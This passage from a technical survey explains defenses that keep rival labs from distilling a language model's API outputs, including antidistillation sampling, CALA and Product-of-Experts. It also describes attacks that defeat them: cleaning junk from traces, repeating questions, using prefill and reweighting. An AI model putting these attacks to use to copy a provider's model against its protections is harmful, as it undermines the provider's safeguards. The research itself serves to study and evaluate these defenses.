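$E$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. $A$ and $B$ are long, thin matrices of rank 32, because a full matrix over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would be too large to train. The learned part adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

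Like Ye and colleagues, Fang and colleagues try to reduce conditional mutual information, but they can't compute it for long texts, so they use the student's gradient as a substitute. They train the matrix to keep the correct next token likely while turning a proxy student's gradient away from the direction that the original logits would give. MAD, the prediction-poisoning method, has the same aim, but Fang and colleagues solve the problem once, in training, instead of for every query. The proxy's gradient ended up about 101 degrees away from its original direction.

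The teachers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Qwen2.5-7B alone on 500 problems from MATH. On the MATH problems, the defense lowered the teacher's accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%. The table gives the accuracy of the teacher's students under standard distillation.

| Student | Worked solutions only | With original logits | With transformed logits |
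|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.8% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.8% | 23.4% | 18.4% |

Distilling from the original logits raised students' accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.6 points over training on the data set's worked solutions alone, and the transformed logits lowered it by more than that. On GSM8K, the largest drop among students not used to train the matrix was 12 points, from 62.9% to 51.0%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The proxy models used to train the matrix dropped by up to 15 points when trained as students. On MMLU, most drops were between 1 and 3 points. Fang and colleagues tried four distillation losses and several weights for the teacher's signal, but they did not test a student whose owner knew about the matrix.

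Such an owner might be able to reverse the defense. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix never increases the information in them, but the information can stay the same. A matrix of the form $E+AB$ almost always has an inverse, and then the defense scrambles the logits without removing any information, so $Z$ can be recovered from $Z'$. Repair attacks exploited the same weakness in classifiers. An attacker would first have to estimate the matrix, which is difficult without examples of the original logits, and nobody has yet reported trying.

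The threat is also limited, because logit distillation requires a student with the same vocabulary as the teacher and an API that returns a score for every token. OpenAI's API returned scores for at most 20 tokens per position.

### Why labels and text get past soft-label defenses

As with prediction poisoning, a student can discard the Nasty Teacher's scores and train on its labels. In the BMW example, the ordinary network and the nasty one both return "BMW". On CIFAR-10, the two real teachers differed in accuracy by 0.57 points, and a student trained on the nasty one's labels would lose little beyond that difference.

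Minimizing conditional mutual information has the same limit. Fang and colleagues point out that this quantity reaches zero when the scores carry no information beyond the correct label, and distillation then becomes ordinary training on labels. At best, this kind of defense therefore reduces the API to label-only answers.

Text distillation is similar, because the student sees the chosen tokens but not their probabilities. If the API always picks the most probable token, changes to the probabilities of the other tokens never appear in the text. If it samples at temperature 1, a false peak like the carrot's, with a probability of 0.0067, appears about once in 150 tokens. That is too rare to mislead a student much, but a customer would notice the roughly three wrong words in a 500-token reply.

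Ngo and Chattopadhyay observe that a defense against logit distillation can corrupt the scores and leave the text fluent, but a defense against text distillation has to change the text. DOGe changes the text, so it can affect a student trained on it, but it also sometimes gives readers reasoning they can't follow.

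## Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) introduced a method that, like DOGe, changes the text itself, but doesn't retrain the teacher. The provider changes only the rule that picks each token, to favor tokens that would make a student worse. The method aims to produce text that a student would gain nothing from but that the unmodified teacher might plausibly have written.

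### How much one token teaches

The provider needs a proxy student, with parameters $\theta_P$, and a task to protect. A loss $\ell(\theta_P)$ measures the proxy's performance on that task and is low when the proxy gives good solutions a high probability. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of the training questions, had the teacher answer them, and measured how well the proxy predicted those answers.

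Suppose the teacher has written the tokens $x_{1:t}$ and is about to choose the next one. For each candidate $x$, the provider works out what would happen if the proxy trained on it. One step of gradient descent, of size $\eta$, moves the proxy's parameters to

$$\theta_P^+=\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)$$

This makes the proxy more likely to write $x$ in the same place. It also changes the proxy's loss on the protected task by

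$$\Delta(x)=\ell(\theta_P^+)-\ell(\theta_P)$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is negative, the token teaches the proxy something useful for the task. If it is positive, training on the token does damage. The API then samples the next token with probability

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)+\lambda\,\Delta(x)\Big)$$

where $\theta_T$ stands for the teacher's parameters, $\tau$ is the sampling temperature and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary sampling. Savani and colleagues call $\Delta$ a penalty because it hurts the student, but a positive value makes the teacher more likely to choose the token.

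This rule is impractical to run as written because each candidate token needs its own gradient and its own evaluation of $\ell$ over all the protected questions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token reply would take 50 million of each.

### Two forward passes instead of thousands of gradients

For a tiny training step, the change in the loss is proportional to the size of the step. Dividing by $\eta$ and letting it shrink toward zero gives

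$$\lim_{\eta\to 0}\frac{\Delta(x)}{\eta}=\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets are an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The gradient on the left, called $g$ below, is the direction in which the proxy gets worse at the task fastest. The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $x$ would move the proxy. The inner product is positive when training on $x$ would move the proxy toward worse performance. The factor $\eta$ can be dropped because adjusting $\lambda$ compensates for it.

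The direction $g$ does not depend on the candidate token or the customer's question, so the provider can compute it once and store it. So far, the calculation is the same as in gradient redirection, Mazeika and colleagues' defense for classifiers, with $g$ as the chosen direction. A classifier's API can return the shifted probabilities, but a chat API returns only the chosen token, so the shift has to affect which token is sampled.

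The other gradient still differs for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid computing it by using the fact that the inner product can be read the other way round, as the rate at which $\log p(x)$ changes when the proxy's parameters move along $g$. To estimate that rate, the provider moves the parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ in each direction and compares the results:

$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

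In practice, the provider prepares two copies of the proxy in advance, one slightly worse at the task than the original and one slightly better. A token gets a positive score if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the better copy does. One forward pass produces the probabilities of all tokens, so one pass through each copy is enough to score the whole vocabulary.

If the distance $\epsilon$ is too small, rounding error in the models' 16-bit number format outweighs the difference between the two copies. If it is too large, the estimate no longer describes a small step. Savani and colleagues chose 0.01 after comparing the estimates with exact values on a 3-billion-parameter model. Computing the exact inner product while sampling gave similar results, but it prevented the use of some fast software and slowed sampling by a factor of about eight.

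### A worked example

In an example with three candidate tokens, the proxy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The worse copy of the proxy gives them 0.396, 0.404 and 0.200, and the better copy gives them 0.404, 0.396 and 0.200. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the score for A is $(\ln 0.396-\ln 0.404)/0.02=-1$, the score for B is +1 and the score for C is 0.

The teacher gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a temperature of 1, the rule multiplies each probability by $e^{0.5\hat\Delta}$, which gives 0.364, 0.495 and 0.100. Dividing by their sum, 0.959, gives 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, so token B, the harmful one, is now the most likely.

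The new rule also raises the expected score of the chosen token, from $0.6\times(-1)+0.3\times 1=-0.3$ under ordinary sampling to about $+0.14$. Training on the text therefore makes the student worse instead of better.

Now suppose the teacher is finishing a sum and gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999 and a wrong one 0.001. With the same scores and the same $\lambda$, the wrong digit's probability rises only to 0.0027. The method therefore mainly affects tokens where the teacher has several reasonable ways to continue, such as the wording of a step, and mostly leaves alone tokens that the teacher gives a probability close to 1. As a result, the teacher's outputs can be worse training data without every answer being wrong.

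### What students learned from the altered text

In their main experiments, Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, the same reasoning model that Li and colleagues defended with DOGe. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, which has a different developer and vocabulary. They generated traces on GSM8K, MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU, then fine-tuned the student on them for four passes through the data.

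*Antidistillation Sampling* compares its method with plain temperature sampling. Raising the temperature makes the teacher choose unlikely tokens more often, which lowers its accuracy and might make its text worse training data. If antidistillation sampling worked only by adding mistakes, temperature sampling would protect the teacher equally well at the same accuracy.

On GSM8K, the undefended teacher got about 90% of the problems right. Antidistillation sampling pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation while the teacher still got about 70%. When only the sampling temperature was changed, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did that badly. The student's accuracy before distillation is a fairer baseline here than in Allouah and colleagues' test of the same model, because Savani and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt to show the undistilled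 student how to write out an answer.

Still, a fall in teacher accuracy from 90% to 70% triples the number of wrong answers that customers receive. Kolter (2025), one of the method's inventors, said in a talk, also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, that this was "not a practical approach yet". Gentler settings reduce the teacher's accuracy less but also protect less. In Kolter's figures, when the teacher is at 80%, the student falls from 62% to about 45%. The best result for a provider is at the mildest end, where the teacher dropped from 90% to 89% and the student from 65% to 56%. Temperature sampling with the same loss in teacher accuracy had no effect on the student. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which uses the method as its running example, gives the trade-off as roughly a 40% loss for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher.

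In Savani and colleagues' NeurIPS paper, antidistillation sampling that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 5 points lowered the student's by about 20 points on one benchmark, 10 on another and only 3 on the one they marked as hard, presumably MATH. A 3-billion-parameter student learns little from MATH traces, so there was little gain for the defense to prevent.

Two checks support the explanation that the scores carry information about learning. First, Savani and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores among the tokens and flipped some of their signs, which kept the size of the perturbation but left it untargeted. This version protected the teacher less well at the same accuracy. Second, they tracked the student's loss during training. It fell on the altered traces, so the student was learning them, but rose on the protected questions. The method still worked when the teacher, proxy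 and student all came from the Llama family or all from the Qwen family, and with a proxy half the size.

The experiments all favored the defender because the questions used to compute $g$, the student's training questions and the final test came from the same benchmark. A real provider doesn't know which skill an attacker wants, so it would have to choose a loss $\ell$ that covers mathematics, code and everything else it sells. Savani and colleagues note that $\ell$ can be as broad as the provider likes, but a single direction $g$ for many skills may well be weaker on each of them. A provider that cares mainly about one dangerous skill is in a better position, since it could base $\ell$ on that skill alone.

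### What customers pay

Generating each token takes two forward passes through the proxy and one through the teacher. Savani and colleagues used a proxy about half the teacher's size, so they estimate that the method doubles the computation. The proxy must also share the teacher's vocabulary, because the rule adds the two models' scores for each token. A large provider would normally have a small model of its own with the same vocabulary.

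Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, measured the speed and memory use of antidistillation sampling on one Nvidia H100 processor while testing a competing defense. The undefended teacher produced 829 tokens a second and took 25.8 seconds for a batch of 64 questions. With antidistillation sampling, it produced 465 tokens a second, which is consistent with a doubling of the computation per token, but a batch took 89.2 seconds, about three and a half times as long. Peak memory rose from 20 to 39 gigabytes.

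The two speed figures are consistent only if the replies also got longer, from about 330 tokens to about 650. Some of the extra text is rubbish. Kolter had already noticed fragments of computer code in answers about schoolchildren's pocket money. Dao and colleagues report worse cases. In one, the teacher works out how many more cows a farmer needs, writes the word "Piston" about 300 times, and then gives the correct answer, 2. In another, at the strongest setting, it correctly works out that a man will spend $15 on jello, then repeats Chinese characters about 900 times. Dao and colleagues use the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where the answer stays right but the reasoning becomes unreadable.

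The sampling rule probably explains the junk, because it doesn't limit the size of $\lambda\hat\Delta$. At a temperature of 1, a token with a teacher probability of one in a million has a real chance of being sampled if $\lambda\hat\Delta$ reaches 12, which multiplies the token's weight by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. Once such a token is sampled, the teacher has to continue a text that contains it, and language models readily fall into repeating themselves.

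Much of this damage doesn't show in the accuracy figures, because Dao and colleagues ended each trace with a fixed phrase that opens the final answer. The teacher then had to give an answer however badly the text had gone off course. In the jello problem, it had already found the answer before the Chinese characters began. An ordinary API adds no such phrase, so a customer would get a page of repeated characters and pay the full price per token for it.

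### Moving the defense into training

Dao and colleagues' alternative, CALA, does the work in advance. They freeze the teacher and train a small extra module, an adapter, which reads the teacher's last internal state $h$ and adds a correction $A(h)$ to its logits $\tilde z$. When a customer sends a question, the API samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tilde z+\delta\,A(h)\big)$$

and needs no proxy. The strength $\delta$ runs from 0, which is the original teacher, to 1, and the provider can change it without retraining. DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer, has no such dial.

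A proxy student still supplies the training signal. At each training step, Dao and colleagues compute how the proxy would learn from the teacher's ordinary traces and move a copy of it a little in the opposite direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at imitating those traces. Training pulls the adapted teacher's probabilities toward those of the damaged copy. It counts only the copy's 50 most likely tokens, which is meant to keep the teacher away from the junk that antidistillation sampling can let in. Positions where the copy's predictions are uncertain count for more, since a predictable token leaves little room for change. The researchers discard the copy after each step.

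On its own, this would ruin the teacher, so two other terms limit its effect. One keeps the adapted probabilities of the original teacher's top 50 tokens close to their original values. The other keeps the adapted probabilities compatible with the prediction from one of the teacher's middle layers, on the theory that middle layers already favor fluent text but not yet specific facts.

The protective and restraining terms often pull in opposite directions, and a fixed balance between them can let one cancel the other. Let $d_u$ be the gradient of the restraining terms and $d_a$ the gradient of the protective one. CALA updates the adapter with

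$$d=d_u+\mu\,d_a,\qquad \mu=\max\Big(0,\ \kappa-\frac{d_u\cdot d_a}{\|d_a\|^2}\Big)$$

and Dao and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.5. Suppose $d_a=(1,0)$ and $d_u=(-0.3,1)$. The restraining terms would undo some of the protection, so $\mu$ is $0.5+0.3=0.8$ and the update is $(0.5,1)$. If $d_u$ were $(0.7,1)$, it would already push far enough in the protective direction, and $\mu$ would be 0. The rule finds the update closest to $d_u$ that still makes a guaranteed amount of progress on protection.

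### How well the adapter works

Dao and colleagues kept the same teacher and student and trained the adapter on 6,800 mathematics questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy. They compared CALA with antidistillation sampling and plain temperature sampling. The table gives averages over three runs on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini scored the fluency of the traces from 1 to 100, regardless of whether the answers were right. The student solved 43.5% of the problems before distillation.

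| Method and setting | Teacher | Student | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 59.8% | 56.1% | 37 |
| Antidistillation sampling, $\lambda=0.016$ | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| Antidistillation sampling, $\lambda=0.024$ | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88 |
| Antidistillation sampling, $\lambda=0.032$ | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| Antidistillation sampling, $\lambda=0.040$ | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |
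| CALA, $\delta=0.25$ | 89.4% | 56.1% | 98 |
| CALA, $\delta=0.75$ | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94 |
| CALA, $\delta=0.80$ | 79.9% | 47.7% | 88 |
| CALA, $\delta=0.85$ | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79 |

The rerun supports the main claim for antidistillation sampling. When the teacher using it was 66% accurate, the student ended less accurate than it started. The student trained on high-temperature samples reached 56% accuracy, even though its teacher was only 60% accurate.

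Dao and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit that Savani and colleagues found for mild antidistillation sampling. With the teacher at 89% accuracy, the student trained on its outputs scored 3 points higher than the student trained on the undefended teacher's outputs at the same temperature, whereas Savani and colleagues had found a 9-point loss. Dao and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature and trained for three passes instead of four, which may explain some of the difference. The effect of a given strength $\lambda$ also varies between setups. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, 0.040 lowered the teacher to 66%, while in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* the teacher stayed at or above 70% up to 0.107, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 0.18 as the highest of its three settings. A provider would have to find its own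 value for each model.

CALA's mildest setting did no better. Dao and colleagues report a 4.5-point advantage over antidistillation sampling at that setting, but the student scored only 1.4 points below a student of the undefended teacher, which is within the variation between runs. CALA starts to help when the provider accepts a bigger loss of accuracy. With the teacher near 80%, it removed about 70% of the 14 points that the student would have gained from distillation, while antidistillation sampling removed about half. At that accuracy, customers get twice as many wrong answers as they would from the undefended teacher.

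The improvement in fluency is larger. Near 80% teacher accuracy, CALA's traces scored 88 and those of antidistillation sampling scored 65. The scoring instructions fail any trace that contains non-English characters, which severely penalizes the typical fault of antidistillation sampling, but an English-speaking reader would do the same. The comparison may be unfair because Dao and colleagues restricted CALA to the 50 most likely tokens at each step and don't mention doing the same for antidistillation sampling. That simple restriction might have removed much of the junk from its traces. CALA also produces some junk. It sometimes inserts the stray word "absurd" into a trace, and at the strongest setting one trace was about 1,000 blank lines followed by a wrong answer. CALA runs much faster than antidistillation sampling, at 31.5 seconds a batch.

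Readable reasoning can still be wrong. Dao and colleagues checked 50 traces from each method by hand, without knowing which method produced them, with teacher accuracy at about 79%. They found the reasoning fully valid in 36 of CALA's traces and 31 of the other method's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other 14 CALA traces contained a false step, a gap or an answer that didn't follow. They did not check traces from the undefended teacher, so it is unknown how many of these faults CALA added.

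Outside GSM8K, neither defense achieved much. On MATH, distillation from the undefended teacher raised the student's accuracy only from 9.7% to 14.1%, so a defense had only about 4 points to remove. On MMLU, distillation doubled the student's accuracy from 25.6% to 51.2%. Antidistillation sampling reduced this to 43.6% with the teacher at 62%, and CALA reduced it to 47.0% with the teacher at 63.5%, so the student kept most of its gain under both defenses. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since 25.6% is about what guessing among four options would give.

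The choice of student mattered just as much. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, learned less from CALA's traces than from those of antidistillation sampling at every setting. Qwen2.5-3B showed the opposite pattern. At the strongest setting, it scored 67.7% after training on CALA's traces, above the defended teacher's 65.1%, and 54.3% after training on those of antidistillation sampling. CALA's proxy was a smaller Qwen model, so CALA should have worked best against a Qwen student. Qwen2.5-3B was probably already good at these problems, but Dao and colleagues don't report its score before distillation.

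It is also unclear how much the conflict-aware rule contributes. Dao and colleagues report that removing it raised the student's accuracy from 34.2% to 42.0%, at a teacher accuracy of 65% to 67%. But the 34.2% comes from a single run, and the three-run average at that setting is 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. There is better evidence that the term tying the adapter to the original teacher helps. Without it, the teacher's accuracy fell to 70.1% at a setting where the full method kept it near 83%, and the student still reached 52.1%.

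Dao and colleagues also tested DOGe, using its official code. Some versions of the defended teacher dropped to about 31%. The usable versions scored 83% to 87%, but their students still reached 55% to 57%, barely below the student of an undefended teacher.

All of these students trained on unfiltered API outputs. In one further test, the distiller first discarded the 20% of traces that were least likely under the untrained student. This raised the score of the student trained on traces from CALA's strongest setting from 34.2% to 44.6%, just above its score before distillation.

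## Antidistillation sampling against students that adapt

Most of the students in the previous section trained on each reply exactly as the API returned it. But anyone who read a few defended replies would notice the repeated words and stray characters, and would probably try to work around them. Three studies from 2026 retested antidistillation sampling against attackers who clean up the text, ask for more of it, give some replies more weight in training, or keep training the student afterwards.

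### Describing the attacker

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes an attacker by three items, $(Q,D,P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the number of API calls, and the data budget $D$ is the number of different questions the attacker has available. The interface profile $P$ covers what the API lets a caller send, what the provider does to a reply before releasing it, and what the API returns. The paper sets no limit on what the attacker does on their own computers, such as cleaning text or training the student, because the provider can't limit it.

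Earlier tests assumed one call per question, so $Q=D$. The Zurich researchers separate the two because good new questions are hard to produce in bulk, while repeating an old one takes only one more call. An attacker with more calls than questions can repeat the questions the teacher got wrong.

The researchers used the same teacher, proxy and student models as Savani and colleagues, and the same 5,231 GSM8K training questions. They focused on defense strengths from $\lambda=0.055$ to $0.107$, where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems.

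### Deleting the junk

Their first change required no extra calls from the attacker. Defended traces often fall into loops like the ones Dao and colleagues found, so the researchers wrote a script that shortens runs of five or more identical characters to one, removes consecutive identical lines and collapses repeated phrases of up to six tokens. They ran it three times over every trace before training.

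The most impressive result for antidistillation sampling was that, without this cleaning, the stronger settings pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation. After cleaning, the student ended above that baseline at every strength in the range. Much of the harm to the passive student therefore came from junk that an attacker can remove without knowing which defense the provider uses.

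Adding a second cleaning step worked better still. GPT-4o mini listed the positions of the remaining junk tokens, which were then deleted. Because this step only removed tokens, it couldn't add any of GPT-4o mini's own knowledge. After this, the student lost about as much accuracy as the teacher did, so the defense hurt customers and copiers about equally. Discarding the traces with wrong answers barely helped. Deleting tokens to which the student assigned low probability made the results worse, probably because some of them were worth learning.

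### Asking the same question again

With the number of calls fixed at 5,231, repeating failed questions gave no clear benefit over asking each question once. The student got more correct solutions but saw fewer different problems. But at the three mildest strengths of the defense, making twice as many calls as there were questions brought the student close to the accuracy it would have had after training on ordinary temperature samples. That is about 10,500 calls, far fewer than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three rival laboratories.

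Stronger settings required more calls to recover the student's performance. The researchers propose basing the attacker's budget on how often a customer would have to retry to get a correct answer from the degraded teacher. This "matched-utility budget" is the number of questions multiplied by the average number of attempts a customer would need, so an average of two gives the attacker 10,462 calls. A stronger defense makes customers retry more often, so the provider must also assume a larger budget for the attacker. At the higher strengths in the range, the matched budget restored almost all of the student's performance, a result interpolated from the budgets the researchers ran. They left out questions that the teacher failed 16 times in a row, so the true matched budget is larger than their estimate.

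The calculation assumes that both the customer and the attacker can recognize a wrong answer. GSM8K comes with an answer key, and an attacker can test code by running it, but a customer asking for legal advice usually can't tell which replies to retry. An attacker usually can't either, and would have to use something like a majority vote among several replies.

### Choosing the first word

Some APIs let the caller write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. DeepSeek offers it, and Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. The Zurich researchers used it to start every reply with the word "First", which raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student came close to full recovery at every strength in the range. The paper presents this as one token neutralizing the defense, but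 the attack also used the cleaning script and repeated questions.

One word can matter this much because the defense mainly changes tokens where the teacher gives several options substantial probability. The start of a trace is such a point, and junk often appears there and at paragraph breaks. Fixing the first word removes that uncertainty and makes later tokens more predictable. In one example, the defended teacher adds up a shopper's purchases wrongly and concludes that her shoes cost \$129. In a new attempt that starts with "First", it gets the right answer, \$41, although the stray name "Werner" still appears.

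The Zurich researchers did not test other settings an API might expose, such as the sampling temperature. The sampling rule suggests that temperature would matter. The rule adds $\lambda\hat\Delta$ to the teacher's log-probability divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the weight of that log-probability and leaves $\lambda\hat\Delta$ unchanged. In the previous section's three-token example, the defense raised the probability of the harmful token B to 0.52 and cut A's to 0.38. At a temperature of 0.5, A would again be more likely than B, at 0.58 to 0.39. A provider could prevent this by ignoring the caller's temperature or by scaling $\lambda$ with it. The researchers also did not test attackers with fewer calls than questions, APIs that return log-probabilities, or the defense combined with summarized reasoning.

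### The distillation game

Allouah and colleagues ask what an attacker should do with replies already in hand, and what a provider should do in anticipation. They treat the problem as a game. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the undefended teacher gives reply $y$ to question $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ be the same for the defended model that the provider releases. The attacker need not learn from every reply equally, so $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ stands for the replies as the student weights them in training. A function $v(x,y)$ measures how much the student gains from a reply. The provider picks the released model to make the student's gain small, and the attacker picks the weights to make it large:

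$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)]$$

Both sides have a budget, measured with the KL divergence and averaged over questions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}})\le\rho$$

The fidelity budget $\varepsilon$ keeps the released model close to the one customers pay for. The adaptation budget $\rho$ limits how far the attacker can depart from what the API returned, because an attacker can reweight replies but not invent them. A passive student has $\rho=0$.

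If one side's choice is fixed, the other side's best choice has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{\star}\propto\pi_{\text{rel}}\,e^{\eta v},\qquad \pi_{\text{rel}}^{\star}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}$$

The attacker multiplies each reply's weight by a factor that grows with the reply's value, and the provider multiplies the reply's probability by a factor that shrinks with that value. The budgets determine $\eta$ and $\lambda$.

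In an invented example, the teacher has three ways to answer a question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values to the student of 2, 1 and 0. With $\lambda=1$, the provider changes the probabilities to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the average value falls from 1.3 to 0.65. An attacker with $\eta=1$ then multiplies by the inverse factors and recovers the original probabilities exactly.

In this idealized game, a student with a large enough budget undoes the defense completely. In practice, the attacker can only reweight replies it has received, and it may never receive a valuable reply that the defense has made very rare. Extra queries would increase its chance of receiving such a reply.

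Antidistillation sampling fits this scheme. If $v$ measures how much training on a reply would reduce the student's loss on the protected task, the provider's best choice is the rule that Savani and colleagues approximate token by token. The attacker can make the same calculation with the real student instead of a proxy. For each small batch of traces, Allouah and colleagues' attacker works out which change to the student would most improve it on held-out problems, then gives more weight to traces that push the student that way. A trace that scores 2 points above another gets about 2.7 times its weight. Because this attacker has only one reply per question, the weights compare replies to different questions, whereas the formula compares replies to the same question.

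### A cheaper defense from the same game

The gradient-based value is expensive to estimate for every token the teacher writes. Allouah and colleagues replace it with the gap between the teacher's and the proxy's log-probabilities, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$v(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{stu}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ is the proxy student. A reply has a high value if the teacher finds it much likelier than the proxy does, since it probably contains something the proxy has not learned. Putting this into the provider's best choice gives

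$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{\star}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ takes the place of $\lambda$. This is a weighted geometric average of the two models, applied one token at a time. Allouah and colleagues call the defense Product-of-Experts.

In the previous section's example, the teacher gave tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the proxy gave them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With $\gamma=0.65$, which Allouah and colleagues report for GSM8K, the averaged probabilities are 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. A is still the most likely token, whereas antidistillation sampling ranked B above A. Product-of-Experts also avoids most junk tokens, because a token that has a near-zero probability under both models keeps a near-zero probability.

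The method does damage where the teacher gives the right answer a higher probability than the proxy does. For example, if the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 and the proxy gives it 0.30, the average is only about 0.74 at a temperature of 1.

Allouah and colleagues tested both defenses with the models Savani and colleagues used. The table shows settings at which the two defended teachers are about equally accurate.

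| Data set | Defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

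Reweighting raised the accuracy of students trained on antidistillation sampling's output by about 50% relative to passive training on both GSM8K and MATH. The relative gain for Product-of-Experts was 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. GSM8K gives the clearer result, because the absolute gains on MATH are only about 4 points and scores vary by a point or more between runs. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 points, the adaptive student's by 5 and the passive student's by 23.

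The passive figure of 34% may be unusually low. In Dao and colleagues' rerun with the same teacher and student, a passive student reached 56% when the defended teacher scored 84.5%. If passive students normally do that well, the defense has little effect even on students that don't adapt.

Filtering out bad traces does not explain the reweighting student's gain. Allouah and colleagues dropped every trace that contained characters from an unexpected writing system or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. This raised the passive student's score against antidistillation sampling by 2.6 points, but the reweighting student still beat it by almost 16 points. The Zurich script used a similar idea and did much better, perhaps because it removed only the junk and kept the good reasoning around it, while Allouah's filter discarded the whole trace.

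The strength of antidistillation sampling must also be retuned for every proxy. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion one and kept $\lambda=0.052$, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%, while Product-of-Experts at its old setting kept it at 78%.

Product-of-Experts takes less compute than antidistillation sampling because it needs one pass through the proxy per token instead of two. Its reasoning is also easier to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step, and Product-of-Experts got more high scores than antidistillation sampling on both data sets. A person who rated 30 traces without knowing which defense had produced them mostly agreed with Claude's scores. Product-of-Experts traces also tend to be much shorter, with less of the undefended teacher's hesitation and double-checking.

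The loss of accuracy may be larger for a commercial model. At $\gamma=0.65$ the proxy has almost twice the teacher's weight, so the provider's output depends largely on the small model. That did little harm here because the proxy was nearly as good as the teacher. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, the untuned Qwen2.5-3B solved 75% of GSM8K and 58% of MATH500, a set of 500 problems drawn from MATH. A provider whose best model is much better than its small ones would have to give up more accuracy for the same protection.

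### Why distillation helps later training

A company that distills a rival's model will probably train the student further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* compares students trained on the same questions with distillation alone, reinforcement learning (RL) alone, or distillation followed by RL. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, another set of competition problems.

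| Student | Distillation only | RL only | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

RL alone beat distillation alone for every student in the table, and combining the two worked best. A student's accuracy right after distillation is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the attacker's final model.

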